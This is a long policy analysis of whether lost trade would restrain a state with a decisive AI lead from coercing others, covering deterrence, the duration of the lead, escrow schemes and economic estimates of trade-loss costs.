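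One of Copeland's examples suggests that the prospect of trade can restrain a powerful state. According to an Independent Institute review of his later book, *A World Safe for Commerce*, Nixon and Kissinger offered the Soviet Union a trade deal in 1972. The Soviets then briefly pulled back in Vietnam and let Washington take charge of the Israeli-Egyptian conflict of 1973. After a domestic scandal kept the American government from delivering the trade, Moscow stepped up its support in Vietnam again, moved into several African countries and eventually invaded Afghanistan. Each of these decisions surely had other causes, but the sequence fits the theory.

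However, the Soviet Union was the more dependent side. The theory's main limit here is that Copeland explains war mostly through the choices of the more dependent state, and an AI leader might well be the less dependent one. His most detailed case is Japan in 1941, which attacked the United States after an American oil embargo and three failed rounds of diplomacy. Fordham notes that many Japanese decision-makers thought they would probably lose. He also points out that the United States, the less dependent state, helped bring about the war by using its economic leverage to press for concessions.

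Japan's attack is therefore a warning to a leading state, though it belongs under *K* more than *L*. A leader that wants to avoid a preventive attack has to keep its partners confident about future trade, and it can hardly do that while threatening them.

The theory also contains reasons for a leader to stop trading. Morelli and Sonno (2017), in *On Economic Interdependence and War*, list six things that Copeland thinks can make the less dependent state an unreliable partner, including fear of the other side's growth. A leader that saw its partners copying its AI would have this fear. Richard Maass, the third reviewer in the roundtable, asks why a state that cares only about its security would keep trading with a dependent state if trade helps that state catch up.

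Copeland studied 40 crises and wars between great powers from 1790 to 1991. Economic ties mattered in 30 of them, and he judges his theory consistent with almost all of those. Morelli and Sonno object that he looked only at conflicts, so his sample leaves out cases where trade prevented a war. Fordham gives the example of Britain and the United States, whose relations stayed peaceful after their dispute over Venezuela's border in 1895–96. This bias works against the older idea that lost trade deters war, so Copeland's cases may make trade look like a weaker restraint than it was.

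### AI that needs foreign factories

Expected trade will restrain a leader only if there is a lot of it. Davidson's point that American AI would be worth most in combination with foreign workers and factories suggests that there would be. In his essay for Forethought, he expects most manufacturing to take place outside the United States after human-level AI arrives, even if the American lead is large. He thinks this pattern would then sustain itself, because robots built in Germany or Japan would build the next generation of robots there.

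If he is right, the United States would earn much of the gains from its lead by selling AI services to foreign producers. A break in trade would then deprive it of more than the imports it buys today, because its AI would have fewer factories to run and fewer workers to direct. *L* would therefore include some of the value of the lead. Davidson expects a ban on selling AI services abroad to massively reduce American AI companies' revenue, and he thinks it could drive their customers to Chinese competitors.

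Davidson's reply that a fast-growing leader could soon make up the loss holds only if the leader can replace what its partners supplied. In his example, the United States would have to rediscover ASML's progress before it could make more chips. While the leader still depends on those supplies, the loss recurs every year and grows with the output they would have made possible.

Davidson asks whether American companies might eventually buy up most of the world's factories and machines. The United States would then gain less from conquest, since it would already be collecting the income from them. It would also have more to lose, because foreign governments could confiscate American property in their countries.

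But a German factory that can't compete without American AI depends on the United States as much as American AI depends on the factory. Competition among American companies might keep the price of AI low, but Washington could order them to charge more, and the German owners might have no better offer. A leader has little reason to destroy or give up a factory that makes its AI valuable, but it has a strong reason to seek a larger share of the proceeds. Complementarity therefore protects partners better against abandonment or conquest than against an unfavourable bargain.

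### Withholding supplies while the lead is being built

If the leader needs foreign supplies to complete its lead, losing trade could also reduce its gain from exploitation, but the inequality *pG* > *K* + *L* treats the two as separate. Chipmakers and equipment suppliers that stopped deliveries early enough would reduce both the leader's chance of success and how much it could win.

Suppose a leader could gain 60 by exploiting a finished lead, with a 0.8 chance of success, but would lose 5 in trade and 20 in other ways. The expected gain of 48 exceeds the total loss of 25, so exploiting the lead is worthwhile. But if the leader threatens its partners too soon and they stop shipping chips, its AI advances more slowly, the chance of success drops to 0.5, and the possible gain falls to 40. The expected gain is then only 20, less than the loss of 25.

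If *p*′ and *G*′ are the chance and the gain after supplies stop, the full effect of the break is

*L* + (*pG* − *p*′*G*′).

In the example, this is 5 + 28, or 33. Someone who counted only the value of the lost commerce would put it at 5 and wrongly conclude that trade could not affect the decision.

The 2025 dispute between the United States and China shows that threats to withhold supplies can influence even a very powerful state. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* reports that both governments escalated tariffs and export controls in April, then spent the summer negotiating a de-escalation. In May, Washington warned companies worldwide that using chips made by China's Huawei would violate American export controls. Beijing responded by tightening its export licences for rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics.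 Secretary of State Marco Rubio described the resulting relationship as one of "strategic stability". When President Trump visited Beijing in 2026, Patterson and Mallaby, in *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*, still discussed critical minerals and chip controls as risks to global supply chains.

The episode is only a partial parallel, because neither country was close to a decisive advantage in 2025 and both were withholding trade. It also shows why the restraint may not last. Asia Society observes that once each side recognised how much the other could hurt it, both had more reason to reduce their dependence, which gradually undermines the restraint.

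Even if the leader stays dependent on its partners, they will find it hard to time a cutoff. Their supplies matter most before the lead is complete, and chips they have already delivered will keep working. A leader that understands this will behave well while it stockpiles chips and make its demands later. The partners may foresee this and still keep selling, because stopping early would certainly cost them revenue and the threat might never come. They may also not know how close the leader is to a decisive lead.

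Partners could keep some leverage by delivering in small batches or by keeping control of spare parts and maintenance. Chip production needs every stage of the supply chain, so a single supplier can hold up the whole process. But that supplier would be the obvious target for the leader's threats and would bear most of the burden of protecting the other partners.

Whether a partner would refuse to supply the leader depends on what it expects to happen afterwards. In the example in the previous section, a partner that stood to lose 3 from a break in trade did better to pay the leader 1. But if it expected to pay 1 every year for the next ten years, it would do better to lose 3 now to prevent that than to pay 10 in total. Fear of long domination therefore makes a partner's threat to cut off supplies more believable than the size of any one demand would suggest.

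### Stakes that grow with the economy

Partners could use this early leverage to obtain something more lasting than good behaviour, such as a promise backed by assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its word. Patell and Guest suggest two ways to keep those assets from becoming trivial to a much richer United States. The deposit could consist of things that AI doesn't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or it could grow with the American economy.

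A deposit that grew with the leader's output would continue to deter it from exploiting its partners, as long as the gain from doing so grew no faster than output. Suppose a leader with an output of 100 could gain 8 by breaking its promise, so that a deposit of 10 is enough to deter it. If output and the possible gain both grow twentyfold, the gain becomes 160. A fixed deposit of 10 is then far too small, but a deposit set at 10 per cent of output has grown to 200 and still deters the leader. Even a proportional deposit would fail if the gain rose much faster than output, as it might if the leader came close to a decisive advantage.

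If the leader gets its deposit back on a fixed date, an aggressive leader can wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest's most practical suggestion is to use computing power as the deposit. The United States could house a large number of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The deposit would not need a return date, because the United States would have the use of the chips all along.

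Partners might instead ask for a claim on the leader's AI income, perhaps a fixed share of the profits. This too would grow with the economy, and it would give them a reason to welcome the leader's success. But a leader that broke its promise would keep the money it owed them, whereas it would lose a deposit. The claim would therefore add to *G* unless the partners could enforce it, for example by confiscating what their own citizens pay for American AI services or by cutting the power to American chips on their territory.

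A dominant state could defeat any of these arrangements by taking its property back. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the capabilities a leader used against its victim might also work against whoever held the deposit. If the leader in the example had an even chance of recovering its 200, the expected penalty would be only 100, less than the 160 it stood to gain. Their partial answer is that the holder could destroy the assets at the first sign of an attack. The leader would then have to strike the victim and the holder at the same time, which is harder than striking one of them, though less so for a state that could disable both by cyberattack.

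A penalty could also be automatic, so that no foreign party would have to hold it. Patell and Guest imagine a mechanism that would cut power to crucial American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. They see a rough precedent in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a participant reported a serious violation, unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. An automatic shutdown would be much more dangerous, since a false alarm could cripple American defences. The United States might also secretly build new systems not connected to the mechanism.

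Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such constraints today. A state that already had a decisive advantage would have even less reason to accept them. The best time for partners to ask would be while the leader still needed their chips to gain that advantage, because they could then make the deposit a condition of supply.

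## The case that coercion would gain little, or would be blocked or unnecessary

A leader might refrain from coercion for reasons that have little to do with trade. The risk of nuclear retaliation might make coercion too dangerous, the lead might be too short to be worth exploiting, or the leader might get most of what it wanted through economic growth alone. These arguments have different consequences for trade. The last two are also in some tension, since a lead that disappeared within months would not let its holder outgrow the rest of the world.

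### Nuclear retaliation

Better weapons alone would not let a leader dominate a nuclear power. Patell and Guest, drawing partly on forthcoming work by Coates, say that the leader must also reduce the harm it expects from a retaliatory strike to a level it could accept. The obstacle is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to hit back after a nuclear attack. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, described three ways to remove that capability. The leader could destroy the rival's whole arsenal at once, cut the rival's government off from its forces, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

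Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. They can stay submerged for months in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and modern boats are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI might locate them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that detect surface wakes. Winter-Levy expects the other side to respond with jamming and decoys, such as loudspeakers that play recordings of a submarine. The attacker would also have to find every boat, because a single one could carry as many as 200 warheads. With an independent 95 per cent chance of finding each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of finding them all.

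Russia and China also keep missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks, since it can go through far more satellite images than human analysts can and narrow the area an attacker would have to bombard. But the countermeasures are cheap. Lalwani mentions netting over roads, dummy trucks, and moving the real ones at night or under cloud, none of which requires advanced AI.

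Missile defence would have to stop whatever survived. It would have less than 30 minutes to detect a launch, tell warheads from decoys, and hit objects travelling at 20 times the speed of sound. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or small nuclear devices that a state could smuggle into enemy territory in advance.

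AI's effect on command and control is the most uncertain. A cyberattack might delay a rival's orders long enough for other weapons to reach the rival's launchers. But some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if an attack has destroyed the country, and the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. An attacker also could not test its malware on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a war.

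James Fearon's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025; edited by Jim Mitre and others) centers on the impossibility of testing a disarming strike, which would depend on thousands of uncertain steps all working the first time. Fearon doesn't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the strike's chance of success, since there would be no real data to learn from.

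Fearon also explains why a larger economy would not solve the problem. In a conflict between states without nuclear weapons, the stronger side usually wins. A conflict between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state that cares more can outbid a stronger one. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's output and still can't make it do things it strongly opposes. Having ten thousand times its output might not be enough either.

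*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that AI might overcome these obstacles by making the ocean "transparent", pinpointing mobile launchers, or producing a missile defence that removed a rival's ability to strike back. Aschenbrenner, as mentioned earlier, is more confident. Both describe what might be possible more than how it would be engineered. Fearon objects that if one may imagine any capability that physics permits, there is no limit to the threats and no sensible way to plan for them.

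Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could remove the cost disadvantage of missile defence. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will lose a spending race. But if AI did most of the design and testing, the leader's interceptor might cost $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million. The leader could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that searched the oceans with radar and lasers, and underwater drones to follow the submarines they found. Pimpale thinks this could make a disarming strike realistic by the mid-2030s.

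The example assumes that interceptors become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware, which would leave an interceptor costing as much as a missile. Even the tenfold fall looks optimistic. Pimpale reports that research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending at two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by at most 70 per cent. Pimpale also expects components to become cheaper, citing a device for orienting satellites that can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. Cheaper components might make up the difference, but production would also have to become much cheaper. The argument also assumes that the rival's own AI doesn't reduce the rival's costs.

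Winter-Levy also thinks deterrence is most at risk if AI improves faster than states can adapt. Rivals would see a huge satellite network or missile shield years before it was complete, and could respond by building more missiles or hiding them better. But they might not notice if the United States suddenly got better at analysing data it already had.

Even a leader with the right weapons would need to be confident that they would work. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes the middle position that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible but not certain enough to justify the risk. How much certainty a leader needs is partly a political question. Many academics see little point in destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal, because the rest could still devastate the attacker. But the American government has long held that losing two cities is very different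 from losing 20. A leader with this view might make threats that others would consider reckless.

As long as deterrence holds, trade isn't needed to restrain threats to a nuclear power's survival, because *K* is prohibitive on its own. But deterrence protects only what a state would risk nuclear war over. Fearon expects AI to help its first users take territory from countries without nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's infrastructure. A state is unlikely to threaten nuclear war over a share of TSMC's profits, so the prospect of losing trade could still affect whether another state demands one.

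### How long a lead would last

The gain from exploitation also depends on how long the leader stays ahead. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, doubts that either the United States or China will win outright. He expects an "asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms provide the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into factories and machines. The largest American advantage is in computing power. American firms control roughly 70 per cent of the world's supply for AI, and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. Kahl thinks the best models already differ only marginally for many everyday uses, such as translation and routine coding.

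In January 2026 the strongest models still came from American firms, and Kahl rated them better at reasoning and at using software tools. But Chinese firms such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI were catching up, so the lead was narrower than it had once appeared.

A narrow gap between American and Chinese models weakens any threat by Washington to cut off a partner's AI services, because the partner could switch to a Chinese model and lose little in everyday work. It would lose more in work that needs the strongest models, and switching might leave it dependent on China.

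A short lead limits how much the leader can take, while the damage to its trade may last much longer. In one study that Thoenig collects, trade took about ten years to recover after a war. Suppose that exploiting a lead brings in 15 a year while the lead lasts, but the leader loses 10 to retaliation and an average of 3 a year in trade for ten years. A two-year lead then yields 30, which is more than the 10 lost to retaliation but less than the total loss of 40, so the lost trade makes exploitation a bad idea. A four-year lead yields 60 and is worth exploiting despite the lost trade. In this example, the lost trade changes the decision only if the lead lasts between 8 and 32 months.

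Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that gradual progress would be unlikely to give any state a decisive military advantage, because others could develop their own systems and keep up. Only an extremely rapid or sudden leap would provide that advantage. Those who expect a decisive lead think such a leap is plausible once AI speeds up AI research. Amadori and colleagues quote Aschenbrenner's view that AI could then go from roughly human-level to substantially superhuman in a few months.

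The value of a lead of, say, three months depends on how much progress happens in that time. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that AI would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade if it keeps scaling without a collective decision to slow down. At that pace, ten times the ordinary one, a three-month lead would amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress. If progress were a hundred times faster than usual, the lead would amount to 25 years, about as large as the gap Aschenbrenner sees between the American-led coalition and Iraq in 1991.

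Copying might not keep pace with the leader's progress. Engineers who take apart a foreign robot may need months to understand it and start making their own, and the leader might have replaced it by then. Spying could also become harder if AI systems did most of the research, because fewer people would know the important secrets.

This argument is strong if the followers have only human engineers. But if their AI is only a few months behind the leader's, they can use it to speed up copying, and they already know what has worked. Manufacturing and military adoption may also slow the leader down. Fearon points out that a brilliant idea for drone swarms has to pass through production lines and thousands of small decisions before anyone can use it in battle. Winter-Levy expects states to integrate advanced technology much more slowly than it emerges. Rivals could therefore catch up in AI before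 the leader had turned most of a 25-year lead into weapons.

A brief lead might still be enough if the leader used it to gain a permanent advantage, for example by sabotaging its rivals' AI projects so that they couldn't catch up. Gains of 15 a year with no end date would eventually exceed any fixed loss, so the lost trade would no longer determine whether exploitation was worthwhile. But the leader would have to act within months, using systems it had barely tested, and if it failed, it would face angry rivals that were about to catch up.

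### Outgrowing rivals peacefully

If the lead did last, the leader might not need coercion. In Davidson's growth equation, a larger economy can pull further and further ahead, and Davidson stresses that a country could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone or breaking international norms. *G* counts only what coercion adds, so it shrinks as the leader's prospects from peaceful growth improve.

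In *AI and Grand Strategy*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that the United States should reduce its military commitments and concentrate on the economic sources of its power. In their view, nuclear deterrence already makes the United States secure, but the country still depends on foreign chipmakers and Chinese minerals. China controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal that chipmakers use, and processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. Lonergan and Jensen conclude that good relations with suppliers would serve American AI better than punitive trade policy.

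This advice was written for a world with several centres of power, so it may not carry over to a state that already has a decisive lead. It applies best while a state is still building its lead, when trade helps it win.

To illustrate how much trade could contribute, suppose the leader and the rest of the world each start with an output of 100. If they trade, the leader grows by 20 per cent a year and the rest of the world by 15 per cent. If they don't, the rates are 15 and 8 per cent.

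| | Leader's output after ten years | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade continues | 619 | 405 | 60% |
| Trade stops | 405 | 216 | 65% |

A government that wants its citizens to be rich will keep trading, since its output will be about 50 per cent higher than if it stopped. It will stop if it instead wants the largest possible share of world output, even though its share would also grow with trade. Some other goals, such as military superiority, are also relative, and growth may do little for a government that wants a particular piece of territory or regime change in another country. Peaceful growth therefore makes coercion unnecessary only for a leader that cares mostly about wealth or is willing to wait for its share to rise.

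The figures also depend on trade not spreading the leader's technology too quickly. If copying raised the rest of the world's growth to 20 per cent, the leader's share would never rise above 50 per cent. So the argument that leads are brief weakens the argument that the leader can win by growing.

Rivals might also act before the lead became decisive. Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that saw the leader approaching a decisive military advantage might attack the leader's data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. They think this danger is significant unless the rival fails to understand what is happening, can't detect it, or believes it can still win the race. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any bid for dominance, by anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and think the fear of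 sabotage could stop states from making such a bid.

These fears have some historical basis. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place. A growing economy might also alarm rivals less than a nuclear weapons programme would, and it would give them no obvious moment to strike. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI, and at that stage rivals might still be unsure that they were in danger.

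A leader that feared such an attack might coerce its rivals first, even if it had little wealth to gain from it. *G* would then include the value of preventing the attack, and peaceful growth would no longer be a complete alternative to coercion. The leader could instead try to make waiting more attractive to its rivals. Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, describes positive inducements, such as transparency and agreements to share technology, as one way to avert attacks on AI development, alongside better defences and threats of retaliation.

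Trade could have a similar effect. In the table's example, if rivals attacked and lost their trade with the leader, their growth would fall from 15 to 8 per cent a year, which gives them a reason to wait. But they would have to believe that the leader would keep trading with them after it had outgrown them. Sharing technology might reassure them more, because it would help them keep up, but it would also reduce the leader's lead.

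## What a break in trade would cost a leading state today

The trade loss in the examples so far has been a round number, usually 3 or 5 per cent of the leader's output. Published estimates for the United States range from about 1 per cent to more than 20 per cent. They differ because some cover the end of all trade while others cover a break with one rival, and because economists disagree about how well Americans could replace lost imports.

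### Ending all trade

Hardly any modern country has stopped trading altogether, so economists infer the cost from how people buy imports now. In *The US Gains from Trade*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2018) compare this to valuing a new breakfast cereal, which is worth little to shoppers if they spend little on it or would be nearly as happy with another brand.

In many standard models of trade, these two facts are enough to calculate what a country would lose by ending all trade, as a share of its income:

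1 − *s*^(1/*ε*).

Here *s* is the share of spending that goes to domestic goods, and *ε* is the trade elasticity, which measures how much spending shifts between domestic and foreign goods when their relative prices change. If *ε* is 5, a 1 per cent rise in the relative cost of foreign goods reduces spending on them by about 5 per cent relative to spending on domestic goods.

Imports take about 8 cents of every dollar spent in the United States, so *s* is 0.92. The formula then gives these losses:

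| Trade elasticity | Loss from ending all American trade |
|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7% |
| 5 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 4.1% |
| 1 | 8.0% |
| 0.4 | 18.8% |

The median estimate of the elasticity in the literature is 5, which puts the loss at 1.7 per cent. This is much less than the 8 per cent that Americans spend on imports, because they could spend that money on domestic goods instead and would lose only the difference in value. At an elasticity of 1 they would lose the full 8 per cent, and below 1 they would lose more than the imports had cost them. Belgium, which spends over 30 per cent of its money on imports, would lose 7.7 per cent even at an elasticity of 5.

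Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put the American loss at between 2 and 8 per cent of GDP. Most of the range comes from how much detail a model includes. A model that treats the economy as a single industry gives 1.8 per cent. Dividing it into many industries gives 4.4 per cent, because foreign goods are hard to replace in some industries and the ease of replacing them in others doesn't offset this. The figure rises to 8.3 per cent once the model also includes imported parts and materials, such as a German transmission in a car built in the United States.

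The loss also depends on which countries the imports come from. In a model where some countries' products can replace American ones more easily than other countries' products can, the loss grew from 1.3 per cent in 1995 to 2.3 per cent in 2011. More American imports were coming from China by then, and Chinese products are relatively hard for American producers to replace.

These are long-run losses, after workers and firms have moved into the industries that replace imports. A sudden break would cost more at first. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) sets the short-run elasticity at 0.38 times the long-run one. A long-run elasticity of 5 would therefore be 1.9 in the short run, raising the American loss from 1.7 to about 4.3 per cent.

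But a break is rarely complete. According to *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025), permanent sanctions reduce trade between two countries by 40 to 60 per cent in the long run. If American imports from everywhere fell by half, the domestic share would rise from 0.92 to 0.96, and the long-run loss at an elasticity of 5 would be only about 0.8 per cent.

### Newer and larger estimates

More recent estimates of the elasticity are mostly lower, which implies larger losses. Simonovska and Waugh, in *Trade Models, Trade Elasticities, and the Gains from Trade*, infer the elasticity from differences between countries in the prices of identical goods, which indicate trade costs. The more ways firms in a model can respond to those costs, the lower the elasticity that fits the observed prices and trade. In Horwich's *Richer economic models imply much larger welfare gains from international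 trade* (2025), the richest of three comparable models gives an elasticity of 3.37 for 2017 and gains from trade about 50 per cent larger than the simplest model does. With a domestic share of 0.92, that elasticity implies an American loss of 2.4 per cent.

*Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* (Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024) gives far larger figures. In their model, trade makes American consumption 28.5 per cent higher than it would be without it, and Chinese consumption 31.2 per cent higher. Ending all trade would therefore cost the United States about 22 per cent of its present consumption and China about 24 per cent.

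The difference comes from how they interpret the evidence on tariffs, which most estimates of the elasticity rely on. A tariff hurts an exporter's profits more than an equal rise in shipping or other costs, so it drives more exporters out of the market. Trade therefore responds more strongly to tariffs than to other barriers. To correct for this, Boehm and colleagues combine the immediate response to a tariff, an elasticity of 1.25, with the response after seven to ten years, an elasticity of 2. The long-run elasticity for other trade costs is then

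2 × (1.25 − 1) / 1.25 = 0.4.

This is the last row of the table above. (Their own estimate is higher than 18.8 per cent because their trade data, for 2006, imply a somewhat larger import share.)

The result depends heavily on the short-run elasticity. Raising it from 1.25 to 1.5 roughly halves the American loss, and the gains from trade grow without limit as it falls towards 1. The paper is therefore better evidence that the usual estimate of 2 per cent may be much too low than that the true figure is 22 per cent.

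The American tariffs of 2025 raised average duties from 2.4 to 9.6 per cent, the highest level in eighty years. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) estimate that the net effect was between a loss of 0.13 per cent of GDP and a gain of 0.10 per cent. Consumers lost a sizeable amount, but tariff revenue and higher incomes for American producers roughly offset it. A break in trade could cost more, because a partner that refuses to sell generates no tariff revenue.

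### War damage and lost trade

These estimates all leave out the cost of fighting. The bargaining model of Mayer and colleagues includes it, because each government in the model has to know what a war would cost. The estimated cost to the United States of a war with China peaks in 2014, at 14.4 per cent of real consumption. Dependence on trade accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of this, and almost all the rest is war damage.

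Mayer and colleagues assume that war would shrink real output in the United States and China by 13 per cent, a figure taken from research on how past wars affected output. They lower productivity in both countries by enough to produce that loss. The figure does not depend on how much the two countries trade. The simulated war is conventional and kills no workers. A war fought mostly at sea might do less damage to the American economy, and a nuclear war would do far more.

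The estimate of 1.3 points also depends on assumptions. The simulated war raises the cost of trade between the two countries by roughly half, and the cost of their trade with everyone else by about 3 per cent, so some trade continues. The data cover 1995 to 2020, before the most recent growth in AI and the trade dispute of 2025. American losses rose over most of this period because Americans were buying more from China. China's total loss was also between 14 and 15 per cent, but its main danger was losing American customers. Relative to output, its exports to the United States were about twice as large as American exports to China.

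On these numbers, war damage costs the United States ten times as much as lost trade. In the model, a factory can't easily use more steel to make up for missing chips, but it can switch from Chinese chips to Korean ones at a cost that reflects the average for the whole industry. That average is misleading if nobody else makes the particular chip the factory needs.

### Inputs with no replacement

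Suppose carmakers spend $1 on magnets for every $1,000 they earn from cars, and half the magnets stop arriving. If they can buy replacements at double the price, they spend an extra $0.50. If there are no replacements, they make half as many cars and lose up to $500 in sales, and the firms that supply their seats and steel lose orders too.

Rare earths are close to this case. The United States imported only $170 million of them in 2024, including $120 million from China, according to *China's critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP*. That is less than 0.001 per cent of American output. But China dominates rare earth refining and makes almost 95 per cent of the world's permanent magnets, according to the International Energy Agency's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks*.

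In April 2025, during the tariff exchange described earlier, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which go into magnets for electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. Some carmakers had to cut or temporarily stop production, according to the IEA's *Supply concentration, export restrictions and declining investment*. In October, China added five more elements and claimed control over products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with semiconductors. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that in November Beijing paused the October measures for a year, after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea.

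Washington thus dealt with the immediate problem by bargaining. It has also been trying to reduce its dependence, but this is slow. The American government has wanted a domestic supply chain since China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010. EconoFact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?* finds that the government has succeeded only with the first stages, mining and concentrating the ore. Refining and manufacturing would cost much more in countries with stricter environmental rules.

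The truce still holds, but only through short extensions. On 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that two weeks later, after another summit between Trump and Xi, China also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, to 27 January. Exports for American military use remain forbidden, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the licensing rules of April 2025 are also still in force.

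Estimates of what a full cutoff would cost the United States differ by a factor of more than a thousand:

- Analysts at the bank Macquarie expected controls on a few rare earths and gallium to cost just over $1 billion in a year. Similarly, *Quantifying potential effects of China's gallium and germanium export restrictions* (2024) estimates that losing all Chinese exports of those two metals would lower American GDP by $3.4 billion.
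- The IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* puts the potential direct loss at over $1.5 trillion a year if China enforced all its rare earth controls. That is about 5 per cent of a $30 trillion economy.

The IEA's figure covers production that depends on rare earths, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Some firms would have stocks, find other suppliers or redesign their products. The smallest estimates probably miss much of the damage to firms further down the supply chain. *Rare earths, hard choices* falls between these extremes. It combines three economic models, including one that limits how far firms can replace rare earths and another that traces the effects of restrictions across industries and countries. Modelling of this kind suggests a loss of 0.3 to 0.6 per cent of American output, or roughly $90 billion to $180 billion, with cars and electronics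 affected most.

Even the low end of that range is more than 500 times what the United States pays for its rare earth imports. Events in 2025 fit a moderate loss, since some factories stopped and supplies later recovered. But supplies recovered after China relaxed its controls, so the episode doesn't show how well American industry would have coped with a long cutoff.

### Decoupling into blocs

A leading state might break with a whole group of countries. The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that the present division of the world economy costs $213 billion to $307 billion a year, which is less than 0.3 per cent of world GDP. If the conflict escalated, the loss could reach $6.9 trillion, or 6.4 per cent of world GDP, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The WEF warns that global economic fragmentation is costing*. Countries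 outside the main blocs would suffer most.

Gradual decoupling might not be costly at all. *Playing with Blocs* measures how trade costs changed between 2015 and 2023 as countries moved towards the United States or China. Trade between the blocs became more expensive, but trade within them became cheaper, and the median country ended up with a real income 0.4 to 0.6 per cent higher. This helps a leader that breaks with its rivals and keeps its allies, but coercing those allies would put the cheaper trade within its bloc at risk.

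Coercion can damage trade without fighting. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) distinguish between military conflict, hostility over sanctions and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. Military conflict and sanctions disputes both reduce trade substantially, and retaliation adds to the losses over several months, but diplomatic quarrels have no effect. Aizenman et al. estimate that the deterioration in relations over the past decade has put about $334 billion of trade at risk, half of it between the United States and China.

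### A war over Taiwan

The most detailed recent estimate for a single conflict comes from Bloomberg Economics (2026), which models a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that draws in the United States. In the first year, American GDP falls by 6.6 per cent, Chinese GDP by 11 per cent and world GDP by 9.6 per cent. South Korea loses 23 per cent and Japan 14.7 per cent.

The American loss contains almost no war damage, because the scenario assumes that neither China nor the United States strikes the other's homeland. It comes from three sources:

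1. *Chips.* Taiwan makes 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips, and China stops exporting its own simpler ones. Outside China, production of advanced electronics falls by 75 per cent and production in other industries that use chips by 65 per cent.
2. *Trade.* The United States and China stop trading altogether. American allies and China impose tariffs of 50 per cent on each other, and the fighting disrupts ports across East Asia.
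3. *Finance.* Markets suffer a shock about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

So 6.6 per cent is roughly an estimate of *L*, although it includes losses from a financial panic, which are not strictly lost trade. It is five times the 1.3 points in the model of Mayer and colleagues, mainly because Bloomberg Economics assumes that factories have no substitute for missing chips. If the supply of chips falls by 65 per cent, so does the output of everything that needs them. This assumption is probably too pessimistic for firms with large stocks of chips. But the estimate leaves out Chinese minerals and magnets, and it may understate how far American markets would fall if the supply of AI chips stopped.

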